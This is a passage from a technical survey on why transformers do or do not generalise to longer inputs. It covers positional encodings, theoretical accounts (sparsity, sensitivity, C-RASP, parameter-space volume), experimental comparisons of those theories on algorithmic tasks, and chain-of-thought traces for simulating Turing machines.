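| Learned APE, previous token | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| ALiBi, previous token | 0 | 18% | 100% |
| NoPE, first token | 0 | 16% | 100% |

Among the one-head models, six of the 35 combinations of encoding and task generalised, and α separated those six perfectly from the other 29. In larger models, a high α still nearly always went with success, but a low α was a much weaker sign of failure. The last two rows show that models with extra heads and layers can locate a target in ways that a purely positional theory leaves out.

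The theory covers only one attention head and only positions, so it excludes sorting, addition, and copying distinct tokens by induction, where a token's content identifies the target. Researchers already had a rule of thumb that relative encodings handle fixed distances and absolute encodings handle fixed positions. α is useful for explaining why this rule works, but it does not predict success any better, and its intermediate values did not track degrees of success. The fitted kernel is also not the one a trained transformer learns, and their results sometimes differ. With RoPE and the first token as the target, α was 0.80 at length 30, but the trained models scored only 13%.

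### Encodings that build in the structure of a task

Addition is hard for these encodings because the distance between matching digits grows with the length of the numbers. In 475 + 286, each digit of the second number is four places after the matching digit of the first, and for 30-digit numbers the gap is 31 places. The designer can remove this problem by numbering the tokens differently.

Hanseul Cho and colleagues did this in 2024 with position coupling, which gives all digits in the same column the same position number. In the example, the 5 and the 6 share one number, and the 7 and the 8 share another. The distance between matching digits is then zero at every length, so the model learns a fixed target that still applies to longer inputs. Models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits generalised to 200 digits. Later proofs about sparse dependencies gave a justification for the method.

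Abacus embeddings, from Sean McLeish and colleagues (2024), encode each digit's position within its number. During training, positions are counted from a random starting value, which also trains the vectors needed for longer numbers. Their best models, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit addition problems.

Randomised positions need less knowledge of the task. Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2023) labelled the tokens of each training input with increasing numbers drawn from a range much larger than the input. Five tokens might get the labels 3, 17, 40, 41 and 96. The labels keep the tokens in order, but short inputs can include large labels and large gaps. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) draws the labels from continuous values instead of whole numbers. This helped sinusoidal vectors and RoPE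 more than ALiBi. That difference would be expected if unfamiliar positions were the problem, because ALiBi is less affected by them.

Randomised labels train the model on the position values it will see in longer inputs, but they don't indicate which digits belong together. Position coupling and Abacus supply that information, so they are limited to tasks whose structure the designer already understands. The words of a contract, for example, have no obvious column numbers. The success of these two methods on addition is good evidence about what was blocking generalisation, but much weaker evidence that a transformer would have found the structure by itself.

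### Addition and the luck of the run

Even a well-chosen encoding does not make length generalisation reliable. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* combined randomised positions with a learned relative encoding, reversed answers and index hints. Its best models, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, could add 100-digit numbers. But accuracy at the longer lengths varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of training examples.

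None of the explanations above predicts that variation. Dilution, unseen rotations and kernel transfer all describe what happens to a rule after a head has learned it, but two runs with the same encoding can learn different rules that fit the short sums equally well. A comparison of encodings based on one run each could therefore rank them differently if repeated, which is a good reason to use several seeds, as Altabaa and colleagues did for each of their 27 configurations.

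## Proofs about sparsity, sensitivity and gradient descent

Even when a short program solves a task, training can find it in one run and miss it in another, so the program's existence alone doesn't explain the outcome. Some proofs address this through the data, by counting how many tokens an answer depends on or measuring how easily the answer changes when the input does. Others concern how many settings of the weights solve a task, and whether gradient descent reaches one of them.

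### Answers that depend on few tokens

Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study tasks whose answer depends on a fixed number k of tokens, however long the input is. They call the data for such a task a k-sparse planted correlation, and generate each input as follows:

1. Choose k positions at random.
2. Draw k tokens from a joint distribution that is the same at every input length, and put them at those positions. The answer is a fixed function of these tokens.
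3. Fill the other positions with independent random tokens.

Suppose an input ends in "c a" and the model has to find the earlier "c a" and return the token after it. The answer depends on five tokens, whether the input has 50 tokens or 5,000.

An ordinary attention head scores single tokens, but the idealised heads in the proof score every set of k tokens and average a function of those sets. For k = 3 and 100 tokens, there are 161,700 sets. One such head represents a whole stack of layers. The proof also assumes that a score doesn't change when the whole set shifts along the input, and that a head ignores any set spanning more than some fixed distance, which is called locality.

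The learner picks the head with the lowest expected error on inputs of length L/2 to L. Suppose some head has an expected error of at most δ at every length, L is at least four times the locality distance, and the planted tokens are equally likely to be anywhere in the input. Then the learned head's expected error at a longer length M is at most

L² × M³ × δ

If δ is zero, the error at the longer length is also zero. Otherwise the bound is very loose. For L = 50 and M = 500, the multiplier is about 3 × 10¹¹, though Golowich and colleagues did not try to reduce it.

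The proof relies on the simplifying assumptions that the heads act directly on sets of tokens and that the learner minimises the expected error exactly, without sampling or gradient descent. Unlike the theorem of Huang and colleagues, the guarantee covers only average error, so the learned rule may still fail on rare strings. Locality is the most restrictive condition, but position coupling can remove it by giving related tokens nearby position numbers.

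The experiments used ordinary transformers. In one task, half the tokens were bits and half were markers, and the model had to compute the parity of the k bits that followed special markers. Training inputs had 20 to 50 tokens. Models trained with k up to 8 were almost perfect on inputs of up to 500 tokens, but they failed when k was larger than in training, even at lengths seen in training. Anil and colleagues had found the same with ordinary parity. When training included k up to 10 or 12, models generalised less well to long inputs for the larger values of k.

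Golowich and colleagues also trained a language model on web text with 64 tokens of context and tested it with 128. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 17.59 to 14.74, close to the 14.49 of a model trained on 128 tokens. So the model was using the extra context. For each prediction, they then hid all but five of the older tokens and got nearly the same improvement. However, they chose the five that most helped the model predict the correct next token, which favours the sparse explanation. The result suggests that a few distant tokens matter most in text, but the experiment only doubled a very short context.

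### Why sensitive functions have isolated solutions

Majority and parity both depend on every bit, so sparsity can't explain why transformers succeed on majority and fail on parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) distinguishes the two by their average sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer, and its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of length n.

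The average sensitivity of parity on n bits is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority, a flip can change the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. Of the 32 strings of five bits, 20 have two or three 1s, and in each of these exactly three flips reverse the majority. The other 12 strings have sensitivity zero, so the average is 60/32, or about 1.9. For large n the average is close to 0.8√n, which is about 8 at n = 101, compared with 101 for parity.

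High sensitivity is a problem because attention averages over the input, so flipping one bit typically changes a head's output by only about 1/n. To reverse the answer, the network has to amplify that difference. Layer normalisation can do this by dividing each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so a standard deviation of 0.001 makes differences 1,000 times larger. Hahn and Rofin prove that computing parity on longer inputs requires either larger weights or more amplification of this kind.

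But the standard deviation is tiny only when the entries are almost exactly equal, and a small random change to the weights usually pushes them further apart. If the standard deviation rises to 0.01, the amplification drops to 100 and the network stops responding properly to single flips. The solution is therefore a sharp minimum, where the error is low at one point in weight space and high all around it.

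The main theorem measures sharpness as the mean squared change in output after a small random step in the weights. For parity, with outputs of +1 and −1, sharpness in a wide network approaches about 1 as inputs get longer, however small the step. This equals the mean squared error of a model that always outputs 0. For majority, the lower bound on sharpness is of order 1/√n, where n is the input length, so it tends to zero. A network trained on short strings could therefore have weights very close to a general solution for parity and still fail on long strings.

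On this account, solutions exist but training is unlikely to hit one exactly, whereas on the C-RASP account parity has no program of the right kind. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer has average sensitivity of at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, so it cannot compute parity. They also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity using softmax attention and no layer normalisation. Its position vectors may grow with position, whereas Hahn and Rofin's theorem requires them to stay bounded.

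Hahn and Rofin trained separate models at lengths from 4 to 30. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower for majority and hardly rose. They kept only the runs that fitted the task, and 39 runs fitted parity at 25 bits, so training can sometimes reach sharp minima. The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs, so it doesn't directly explain why Altabaa and colleagues' models could not fit even 8 bits.

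The proof is possible because it examines the region around a solution and leaves out how training reaches it. It also covers only transformers without causal masking.

### How much of the parameter space solves a task

If a function occupies little of the space of possible weights, random starting weights are unlikely to be near it. The share of the space a function occupies also matters for Guess and Check, the learner that Henry and colleagues analysed. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues study this share in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) by drawing all the weights at random from a bounded region.

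They prove that, with probability 1, such a transformer has at least n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5) strings with sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length n, where D is the width and L is the number of layers. For width 128 and four layers, that is about n^10.9. Parity has no such strings, so the set of weights that compute it on long inputs has zero volume. Majority has exponentially many, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights that compute it has positive volume.

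To simplify the problem, the proof considers random weights instead of trained ones. The paper argues that trained models inherit the bias toward low sensitivity, and in its experiments they did keep low sensitivity, but the proof does not cover trained models.

The theorem also rules out the task of returning the first symbol, because every string has sensitivity 1 on that task. Yet transformers learn it at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues reply that the limitation may appear only at lengths beyond those in use. Their theorem assumes layer normalisation without the small number normally added to prevent division by zero. They prove that when this number is included, any fixed transformer whose outputs must clear a fixed margin fails on long enough inputs for every non-constant function. That would include majority, so asymptotic results can be a poor guide to performance at the lengths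 people test.

*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) instead calculates how fast the volume shrinks as inputs get longer. The models it studies have one layer and one head, scale attention by log n, and leave out layer normalisation. They were trained on lengths up to 51 and tested at length 511, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Each accuracy is a mean over 20 runs. In the lookup task, the last token gives a position, and the model returns the symbol at that position.

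| Task | Share of weight settings correct on every string of length n | Accuracy at length 511 |
|---|---|---|
| First symbol | constant | 100% |
| Majority | proportional to 1/(n log n) | 83% |
| Lookup by position | proportional to 1/n³ | 60% |
| Lookup, modified attention | proportional to 1/n | 85% |
| Parity | zero once n is large enough | not tested |

The lookup task shows where the shrinkage comes from. To return symbol k, the attention score has to peak at position k, for every k up to n. An error in one combination of weights shifts the peak by an amount that grows with k², so that combination must be accurate to about 1/n². An error in another shifts the peak by an amount that grows with k, so it must be accurate to about 1/n. Multiplying the two tolerances gives about 1/n³. Zhu and Chiang then changed the attention formula so that the k² error could no longer grow, and accuracy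 rose from 60% to 85%. This is better evidence than the ranking of tasks, because the ranking compares different models. The model for majority had no positional encoding, while the other two had a specially designed one.

Volume doesn't always predict accuracy. With sinusoidal position vectors, the volume for majority shrinks much faster, as 1/(n³ log n), but accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.5%. Zhu and Chiang also get a constant volume for the first-symbol task, where Kövér and colleagues get zero. The log n scaling probably explains this difference, because it counteracts attention dilution.

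### Proofs about gradient descent

A few proofs analyse gradient descent itself, all on narrow tasks. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) give a one-layer transformer a sequence of random vectors and a list of q positions. The model must return the average of the vectors at those positions. They prove that gradient descent reaches zero error, and that the error on longer sequences also tends to zero if each position gets a new random code for every input. The model can't memorise these codes, so it has to learn to match the codes in the list with those in the sequence, which works at any length. In their experiments, error on longer sequences stayed above zero when the codes were fixed.

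The proof is tractable because the vectors are independent and Gaussian, the query and key matrices are combined into one, and training uses the exact expected error instead of an estimate from a sample.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, train a one-head model to decide whether a string contains a target symbol that isn't specified in advance. They prove that three phases are enough: one gradient step on the output weights, one on the attention weights, and then training of the output weights until they converge. Starting with a single attention step fails. If the output weights are all equal, for example, the output is the same wherever the model attends, so the attention weights have a gradient of zero. The first output step has to distinguish the target symbol from the others before the attention weights can learn to focus on it.

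This proof relies on training the layers separately and using no positions. It also isn't strictly about length generalisation, because the training distribution includes strings of every length, although long ones are rare. With 11 symbols, only about 1 string in 38,000 has more than 100 tokens.

*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) assumes that the correct answers come from a teacher model that the one-layer student can match. Gradient descent then recovers the teacher's value matrix and attention scores, and the result extends to inputs from other distributions. The excess error after a given number of steps grows with the fourth power of the sequence length, so doubling the length requires about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error.

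Gradient descent also has provable limits. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) discusses the task of computing the parity of k bits at unknown positions in a longer string. If all bits are uniformly random, no gradient method with finite precision can solve this task in polynomial time. If the training bits are unbalanced in a suitable way, they reveal which positions matter, and a one-layer transformer can learn the task. The markers in Golowich and colleagues' experiment also identify the relevant bits, which may be why their models could learn the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) extends gradient-descent proofs to models that write intermediate steps.

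None of these proofs covers a deep transformer trained in the usual way on a range of short lengths.

### Where the explanations disagree

Sparsity, sensitivity and C-RASP all count against parity, but they differ on other tasks:

| Task | Sparsity | Sensitivity | C-RASP | Small transformers on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | no guarantee | obstacle | outside the class | fail |
| Majority | no guarantee | no obstacle | inside the class | succeed |
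| Copying, repeated tokens | few tokens, but not local | no obstacle | outside the class | usually fail |
| Induction repeated k times | few tokens, local only if hops are short | no obstacle | predicts difficulty | can succeed |

In the majority task, the answer depends on every token, so the theorem of Golowich and colleagues doesn't guarantee length generalisation. Transformers still generalise well on it, which shows that sparsity is sufficient but not necessary.

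Sensitivity does not explain why copying is difficult, because each output token depends on a single input token and so has sensitivity as low as that of the first-symbol task. The difficulty is finding that token by its position, which both locality and C-RASP's restrictions on positions capture.

C-RASP's predictions are least accurate for repeated induction, in which each lookup starts from the token that the previous one returned. The answer depends on few tokens, and most single changes to a random string don't affect it. C-RASP predicts that the task will be difficult because its programs can only count tokens, not match them, but Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that generalised to longer inputs on this task.

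## Experiments that test the theories on small transformers

When two theories disagree about a task, researchers can train small transformers on it to see which is right. Huang and colleagues tested C-RASP this way in 2024, and Altabaa and colleagues compared it with six other theories in October 2026. C-RASP predicted the results well in both papers, but in the second its lead over the other theories was small and depended on how the researchers graded success.

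### Eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages

For every task, including majority and parity, Huang and colleagues trained models on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. Based on their theorem, they expected models with APE to generalise on tasks that have a C-RASP program with periodic and local relations, and models with NoPE to generalise on tasks that have a program without positional relations.

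The eight algorithmic tasks included majority, parity and copying, and largely overlapped with those of Zhou and colleagues. One new task interleaved several majority problems in a single string, and a program can use periodic relations to separate them. The results matched the predictions. For example, copying distinct tokens worked with APE but not with NoPE, as expected, because the C-RASP program for this task needs a local relation to look one position back.

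The 17 regular languages came from a 2020 paper by Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal. As in the Dyck tests described earlier, the model had to list the legal next symbols at every step, and a string counted as correct only if every list was right. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four. Nine of the 13 need no positional relations, and NoPE transformers also generalised on those nine.

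The table shows five of the languages. A star-free language can be defined by which symbols occur and in what order, without counting in cycles.

| Language | C-RASP, no relations | C-RASP, periodic and local | Star-free | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets, at most 12 deep | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No "000" anywhere | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An even number of a's and nothing else | no | yes | no | yes |
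| The last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | no | no | yes | no |
| Even length and an even number of 1s | no | no | no | no |

The fourth language is a small version of flip-flop, in which 0 and 1 are writes and 2 means "ignore". A C-RASP program can count over the whole string or look back a fixed distance, but it can't find the most recent write when any number of 2s may have followed it.

A perfect score on 17 languages is weaker evidence than it seems, because always predicting success would have scored 13. Star-freeness also scores 13, and AC0 membership scores 15. But AC0 membership wrongly predicts failure on majority, one of the algorithmic tasks on which transformers succeed. Earlier papers had already reported many of these successes and failures, so languages chosen later provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that C-RASP membership predicted the results on all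 the languages they chose.

### What the choice of training settings does to the claim

Huang and colleagues tried model settings in order of increasing complexity and stopped when they found one that performed well up to length 100, twice the training length. Only the results at lengths 101 to 150 are therefore a real test, and in effect they show that a model already known to work up to 100 also works up to 150.

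Someone with only strings of up to 50 symbols could not have made this choice, because runs that fit short strings equally well can differ greatly on longer ones, as Anil and colleagues found. The successes therefore don't show that an ordinary training run would generalise.

The search, however, makes the failures stronger evidence than they would be under a single default setting. Huang and colleagues were looking for settings that worked on longer strings, and their models still failed on parity and the four excluded languages.

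### Seven theories and 16 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues turned seven theories into predictions of "easy" or "hard" for a common set of tasks. C-RASP, TC0, AC0 and sensitivity have all appeared above, and the other three are:

- Star-free, which assumes that each attention head looks at exactly one position.
- MPC (massively parallel computation), which treats positions as machines that exchange messages. A task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough.
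- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle), which cuts the input in two at any point. A task is easy if the second part needs only a short summary of the first part and a fixed number of tokens from it.

The models were trained on a mixture of problem sizes from 8 to 32, with 8,192 examples in total, and tested on 14 larger sizes from 48 to 256. Size is the number of symbols for most tasks, the number of bracket pairs for Dyck, and the number of nodes for graph tasks. The 27 configurations combined three model sizes, from two layers to eight, with nine positional encodings.

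With five seeds each, that made 135 runs per task. A task counted as easy if at least one run scored 90% or more at every size up to 256. For tasks with a single answer, this score is corrected for guessing, so 0% is chance accuracy. On parity, a corrected score of 90% means that 95% of answers were right.

Six of the 16 tasks passed: detecting a symbol, majority, two tasks that depend on a few fixed positions, Dyck-1 with unlimited depth, and induction with one lookup. The table compares these results with each theory's predictions, which the last two columns split by type.

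| Theory | Correct | Correct when predicting "easy" | Correct when predicting "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 13 of 16 | 5 of 7 | 8 of 9 |
| Star-free | 10 of 16 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| AC0 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| BAPO | 8 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| TC0 | 8 of 16 | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| MPC | 8 of 16 | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| Sensitivity | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Always predict "hard" | 10 of 16 | none made | 10 of 16 |

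Predicting failure on every task would have scored 10. C-RASP, with 13, is the only theory that scores higher across all 16 tasks. Star-free also scores 10, and four theories score lower.

Seven of the tasks don't distinguish between the theories, because every theory that covers them makes the same prediction. On the other nine, C-RASP is right on eight, constant pessimism on six, star-free on five and the remaining four general theories on three each. C-RASP's lead is clearer on these nine tasks, but they are a small sample, and some are very similar, such as induction with two lookups and with three.

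Sensitivity's only wrong prediction arises because the researchers had to restate the task. The transformers had to write out a sum, but the theory covers only yes-or-no questions about random bits, so the researchers applied it to checking whether a proposed sum is correct. Almost every random proposal is wrong and stays wrong when one bit changes, so sensitivity is very low and the theory predicts that the task is easy.

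### Why predictions of failure do better

Across all seven theories, 27 of 34 "hard" predictions were correct (79%), compared with 33 of 68 "easy" ones (49%). Most of this gap comes from the base rate. Because the models failed on 10 of the 16 tasks, "hard" predictions made at random would be right about 62% of the time and "easy" ones about 38%.

An "easy" prediction is also confirmed only if training succeeds. A proof that a task is easy usually consists of a hand-built solution, which training may never find. For TC0, "easy" is a weaker claim, that the task lies below a known upper limit on transformers. A "hard" prediction, by contrast, counts as correct if the models fail for any reason, including bad optimisation.

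Edge existence, like parity, is a case where the prediction was correct but the explanation is doubtful. The model reads a list of a graph's edges and outputs whether a particular edge is among them. C-RASP predicts that models will fail to generalise on this task, and they did. Altabaa and colleagues then moved the question to the front and labelled every edge during training instead of only the final answer. One configuration generalised to graphs with 256 nodes, so the models seem to have failed originally because of how they learned. The C-RASP proof also assumes an unlimited supply of node names, while the experiment used a fixed pool of 256.

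### The two misses on bounded brackets

C-RASP's first two wrong predictions are for Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 with nesting depth capped at four. It predicted success on both, as did all the other theories that cover these tasks.

Altabaa and colleagues prove that a C-RASP program exists for these bracket languages. The program finds the current depth by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones, and labels each bracket with its depth. It then checks that, at each depth, closing brackets of a given type never outnumber opening brackets of the same type. In "( [ ) ]", the round bracket closes at depth 2, where no round bracket has opened, so the program rejects the string.

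The experiments of Huang and colleagues gave the opposite result for Dyck-1. Their models generalised to 150 symbols with depth caps of 2, 3, 4 and 12. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Huang and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Longest training string | 50 brackets | 64 brackets |
| Longest test string | 150 brackets | 512 brackets |
| Training settings | searched for each task | fixed, apart from model size and encoding |
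| Encodings | learned APE, NoPE | nine, without learned APE |

The tests in the 2026 paper are also much stricter for brackets than for majority. A model has to give only one correct answer for a majority string, but 513 correct lists of legal next symbols for a string of 512 brackets. If errors are independent, getting 90% of these bracket strings fully correct means getting no more than about 1 list in 4,900 wrong.

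Dyck-1 passed without a depth cap and failed with one, probably because the cap creates many more places to make a mistake. In a long random string with no cap, the depth returns to zero only about three times on average, including at the end. With a cap of four, the depth is at 0 or 4 after about one bracket in six, or about 85 times in a string of 512. Each time, the model must recognise the limit exactly and rule out a bracket that would otherwise be legal.

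These two misses are weak evidence against C-RASP, because the theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees success only when the training length exceeds some unknown threshold. A training length of 64 brackets may be too short for a test at 512.

### The dispute over induction

The third failed prediction concerns induction with a single lookup. Altabaa and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program without positional relations can perform this task, yet five of their 27 configurations generalised to size 256. Huang and colleagues, however, had shown that C-RASP with local relations can express "versions of" induction.

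Both proofs can be right because they concern different tasks. Take the string "a b a b a c a" and ask what should follow the final "a":

| Version | Answer | In C-RASP with local relations? |
|---|---|---|
| What has followed "a" most often? | b | yes |
| What has ever followed "a"? | b and c | yes |
| What followed the most recent earlier "a"? | c | no |

A program can handle the first two versions by counting how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs. It needs a local relation to find the symbol one place earlier, but the order of the pairs doesn't matter. The third version, which Altabaa and colleagues tested, depends on which pair came last. All three versions give the same answer if the symbol has occurred only once before, which is why C-RASP covers copying distinct tokens.

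The impossibility proof shows that a C-RASP program for the third version could be used to detect a pattern that C-RASP can't detect. The proof takes any string of a's, b's and e's and replaces "a" with "q a", "b" with "q b" and "e" with "e e", so "b e b" becomes "q b e e q b". At the second q, the program would find the previous q and return the "b" after it, however many e's came in between. It could therefore detect two b's with only e's between them, which Huang and colleagues had already proved no C-RASP program can do.

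The new theorem is stated only for programs without positional relations. But the two results it uses from Huang and colleagues, one about this pattern and one about replacing symbols with blocks, also hold for programs with periodic and local relations. The same argument therefore rules those programs out too, so adding local relations would not have made C-RASP's prediction correct.

However, the experiment hardly tested what the theorem rules out. Its strings were random sequences drawn from four symbols, with no symbol immediately repeated. In long strings, the previous occurrence of the last symbol is therefore four places back on average, and at most eight places back 94% of the time, regardless of the string's length. A C-RASP program with local relations could check those eight places one at a time and score about 92% after the correction for guessing, which is enough to pass.

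So a model could pass the test at size 256 without ever attending further back than it did in training. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the success on this task to relative encodings, which are well suited to short fixed distances. That doesn't prove that the models used such a shortcut, because a model could also pass by comparing tokens directly, which the paper argues attention can do.

Strings with long gaps would distinguish the two explanations, and the flip-flop task includes such strings. Liu and colleagues found scattered errors when 98% of the instructions were "ignore", and Huang and colleagues' models failed on the miniature version. The induction result is a good reason to doubt that counting describes everything attention does, but it is much weaker evidence that transformers learn to find the most recent occurrence at any distance.

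The success also didn't extend to chains of two or three lookups, where no configuration generalised. In separate runs that trained and tested at the same size, models solved chains of two only at size 8 and never solved chains of three. C-RASP predicted these failures, but transformers can express the chains, so the obstacle again seems to be learning.

### No encoding works for every task

The best positional encoding changed from task to task. Models with sinusoidal encodings generalised when they had to return the symbol at a given position among the first 20. Relative encodings worked for induction. Only NoPE with a start token worked for Dyck-1 with unlimited depth. The one success on edge existence used a relative encoding with a separate learned vector for each distance up to 16.

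The Dyck-1 result shows that the choice of positional encoding can matter a lot. The runs that trained and tested at the same size all used RoPE, and their models solved the task only up to 64 pairs. A NoPE model trained on at most 32 pairs could handle 256. This fits C-RASP, because the counting program for Dyck-1 needs no positional information, but one successful run is weak evidence.

Most of the seven theories don't predict which encoding will work. C-RASP partly does, since Huang and colleagues match different versions of it to NoPE and APE. But the comparison uses only one C-RASP prediction per task, based on the version without positional relations. That prediction is checked against the best result from nine encodings, although the theorem links this version only to NoPE. A closer test would evaluate the NoPE runs separately and add models with learned APE to test the version with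 local and periodic relations.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained models in which every head had to attend equally to all earlier tokens, as in C-RASP without positional relations. These models did substantially worse than the best ordinary models on many tasks. C-RASP's account of attention therefore leaves out something that trained transformers use, even if C-RASP often predicts the right outcome.

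### One successful run out of 135

If the single successful run on unlimited Dyck-1 had failed, C-RASP's score would have dropped to 12, and star-free and constant pessimism would both have risen to 11. Most of C-RASP's lead over constant pessimism, the simplest forecast, therefore depends on that run.

Judging a task by the best of 135 runs favours success. If each run had an independent 1% chance of generalising, at least one would do so 74% of the time, so the task would usually count as "easy" even though 99 runs in 100 failed. The runs that trained and tested at the same size had a similar problem. Computing the parity of a few fixed bits passed there, although at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each size from 64 upwards.

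The rule is still reasonable for testing a claim that transformers cannot generalise on a task, since one genuine success refutes the claim. The Dyck-1 run is unlikely to be a measurement fluke, because the same model had to pass at all 14 larger sizes, with 1,024 fresh strings at each. The share of successful runs is a better guide to how easily transformers learn a task, and it varies widely among the tasks that passed.

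The theorems concern correct answers on every string, while the passing threshold allows errors on up to one string in ten. Lin and colleagues make the broader claim that controlled experiments have only ever shown partial length generalisation. A model that gets 95% of long majority strings right may still fail on those with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and random tests include few of the closest cases.

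## Chain of thought and growing vocabularies

In chain of thought, as with a scratchpad, a model writes a trace of intermediate tokens before its answer. Altabaa and colleagues note that a transformer can simulate any computation if it writes enough of these tokens. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes small transformers that had to combine a long sequence of operations. With a trace, their accuracy was perfect at every input length, but it fell to chance when the researchers erased the trace.

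But accuracy often drops when traces get longer than those in training. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, list such failures in algorithmic tasks, logic, planning and symbolic reasoning. Their proposed explanation is that the universality results concern what transformers can express, not whether a learner that has seen only short traces would find the right weights.

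### The TC0 limit

Kraus and colleagues ask which tasks have a chain of thought that Huang and colleagues' idealised learner would extend to longer traces. They use C-RASP programs that read the input and the trace so far and output the next token. If such a program uses only periodic and local relations and answers a yes-or-no question correctly on every input, the question is in TC0, however long the trace. A transformer with no trace is also limited to TC0.

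Very little information about the input reaches the trace. Suppose a program uses three counts and no positional relations, and the input has 100 bits. Each count is between 0 and 100, so there are about 2 million combinations of the three counts and the last bit. Once the trace begins, each count equals its value at the end of the input plus whatever the trace has added. Two inputs with the same combination therefore produce the same trace and the same answer.

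A threshold circuit can skip the trace by computing the counts and looking up the answer in a precomputed table. The table's size is polynomial in the input length, so the circuit stays within TC0. Local relations only add the values of the counts at the last few positions to the lookup.

The same argument shows why chain of thought doesn't make copying possible. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and each needs a different output, but this program can produce at most 2 million different outputs. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) had already proved that C-RASP with chain of thought can't recognise palindromes.

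They also proved that if the alphabet has only one letter, C-RASP with chain of thought can carry out any computation, such as deciding whether the number of a's is prime. This doesn't contradict the limit, because there is only one string of each length, so each table has a single entry. The limit allows a separate circuit for each length and doesn't require a program that generates them all. It therefore restricts how much of the input the computation can use without restricting how difficult the computation on the counts can be.

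Tasks believed to lie outside TC0 include evaluating a Boolean formula and tracking five objects through a series of swaps. Kraus and colleagues prove that, for a task outside TC0, the idealised learner fails infinitely often under at least one schedule of training and test lengths. As with the earlier theorem about tasks outside the class, the test lengths may have to be enormous, so the result doesn't imply failure at twice the training length.

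The limit is compatible with the universality results because those results rely on weights chosen by hand. Many of them also rely on hard attention, where a head attends only to the top-scoring positions. The limit also depends on the positional encoding. Kraus and colleagues expect it to hold for RoPE and ALiBi, although the idealised learner is defined only for NoPE and APE. But Jiang and colleagues prove that adding a special relative encoding makes C-RASP with chain of thought universal, with a guarantee of length generalisation. Nobody has yet trained a language model with that encoding.

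Parity is inside TC0, so a suitable trace can exist, but the format matters. For the input 0 0 1 0 1 0 0, an obvious trace gives the running parity after every bit, with E for even and O for odd:

E E O O E E E

To write the fifth letter, the model has to find the fifth bit, and the distance to it depends on the length of the input. A better trace starts with E and adds a letter only when the parity changes:

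E O E

The model now only has to alternate letters until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input, which requires comparing two counts. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 30 bits. The models generalised to 60 bits with this trace and failed with the obvious one.

### Signposts and logs of changes

A Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, has a finite set of states and a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads one cell, may change the symbol there, switches state, and stays or moves to a neighbouring cell.

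A trace could simulate the machine by rewriting the whole tape after each step, but this requires repeatedly copying an arbitrary string, which C-RASP cannot express. If the trace instead records only the symbols that the machine writes, the model has to find the latest entry for the current cell. This is the flip-flop problem, which C-RASP cannot express either.

Kraus and colleagues solve the copying problem by giving every tape cell a unique token, called a signpost. The tape "1 0 1" becomes "1 c1 0 c2 1 c3", and each log entry includes its cell's signpost, so a model can find a cell by matching tokens, as with index hints. Kraus and colleagues also record each change as a pair, the old symbol and the new one, so that the model doesn't have to find the latest entry.

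Suppose a machine starts on the tape 1 0 1 and takes these steps:

| Step | Cell | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1 | 1 → 0 |
| 2 | c2 | 0 → 1 |
| 3 | c1 | no change |
| 4 | c2 | 1 → 0 |
| 5 | c3 | no change |
| 6 | c2 | 0 → 1 |
| 7 | c3 | 1 → 0 |
| 8 | c2 | ? |

To choose step 8, the model needs to know what c2 now contains. For each symbol, it computes

balance = (1 if the cell started with that symbol, otherwise 0) + changes into it − changes out of it

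The balance is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 for the symbol 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the symbol 0, so c2 contains a 1. This always works because each change adds one to the new symbol's balance and subtracts one from the old symbol's, so the current symbol has a balance of 1 and every other symbol has 0.

A log of written symbols alone would not be enough. Writing 1, 0, 1 to c2 leaves a 1 there and writing 1, 1, 0 leaves a 0, but the counts of 0s and 1s are the same in both cases.

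Each step takes four tokens: the state, the signpost, a separator and the log entry. The trace is therefore only a constant factor longer than the machine's running time.

### C*-RASP

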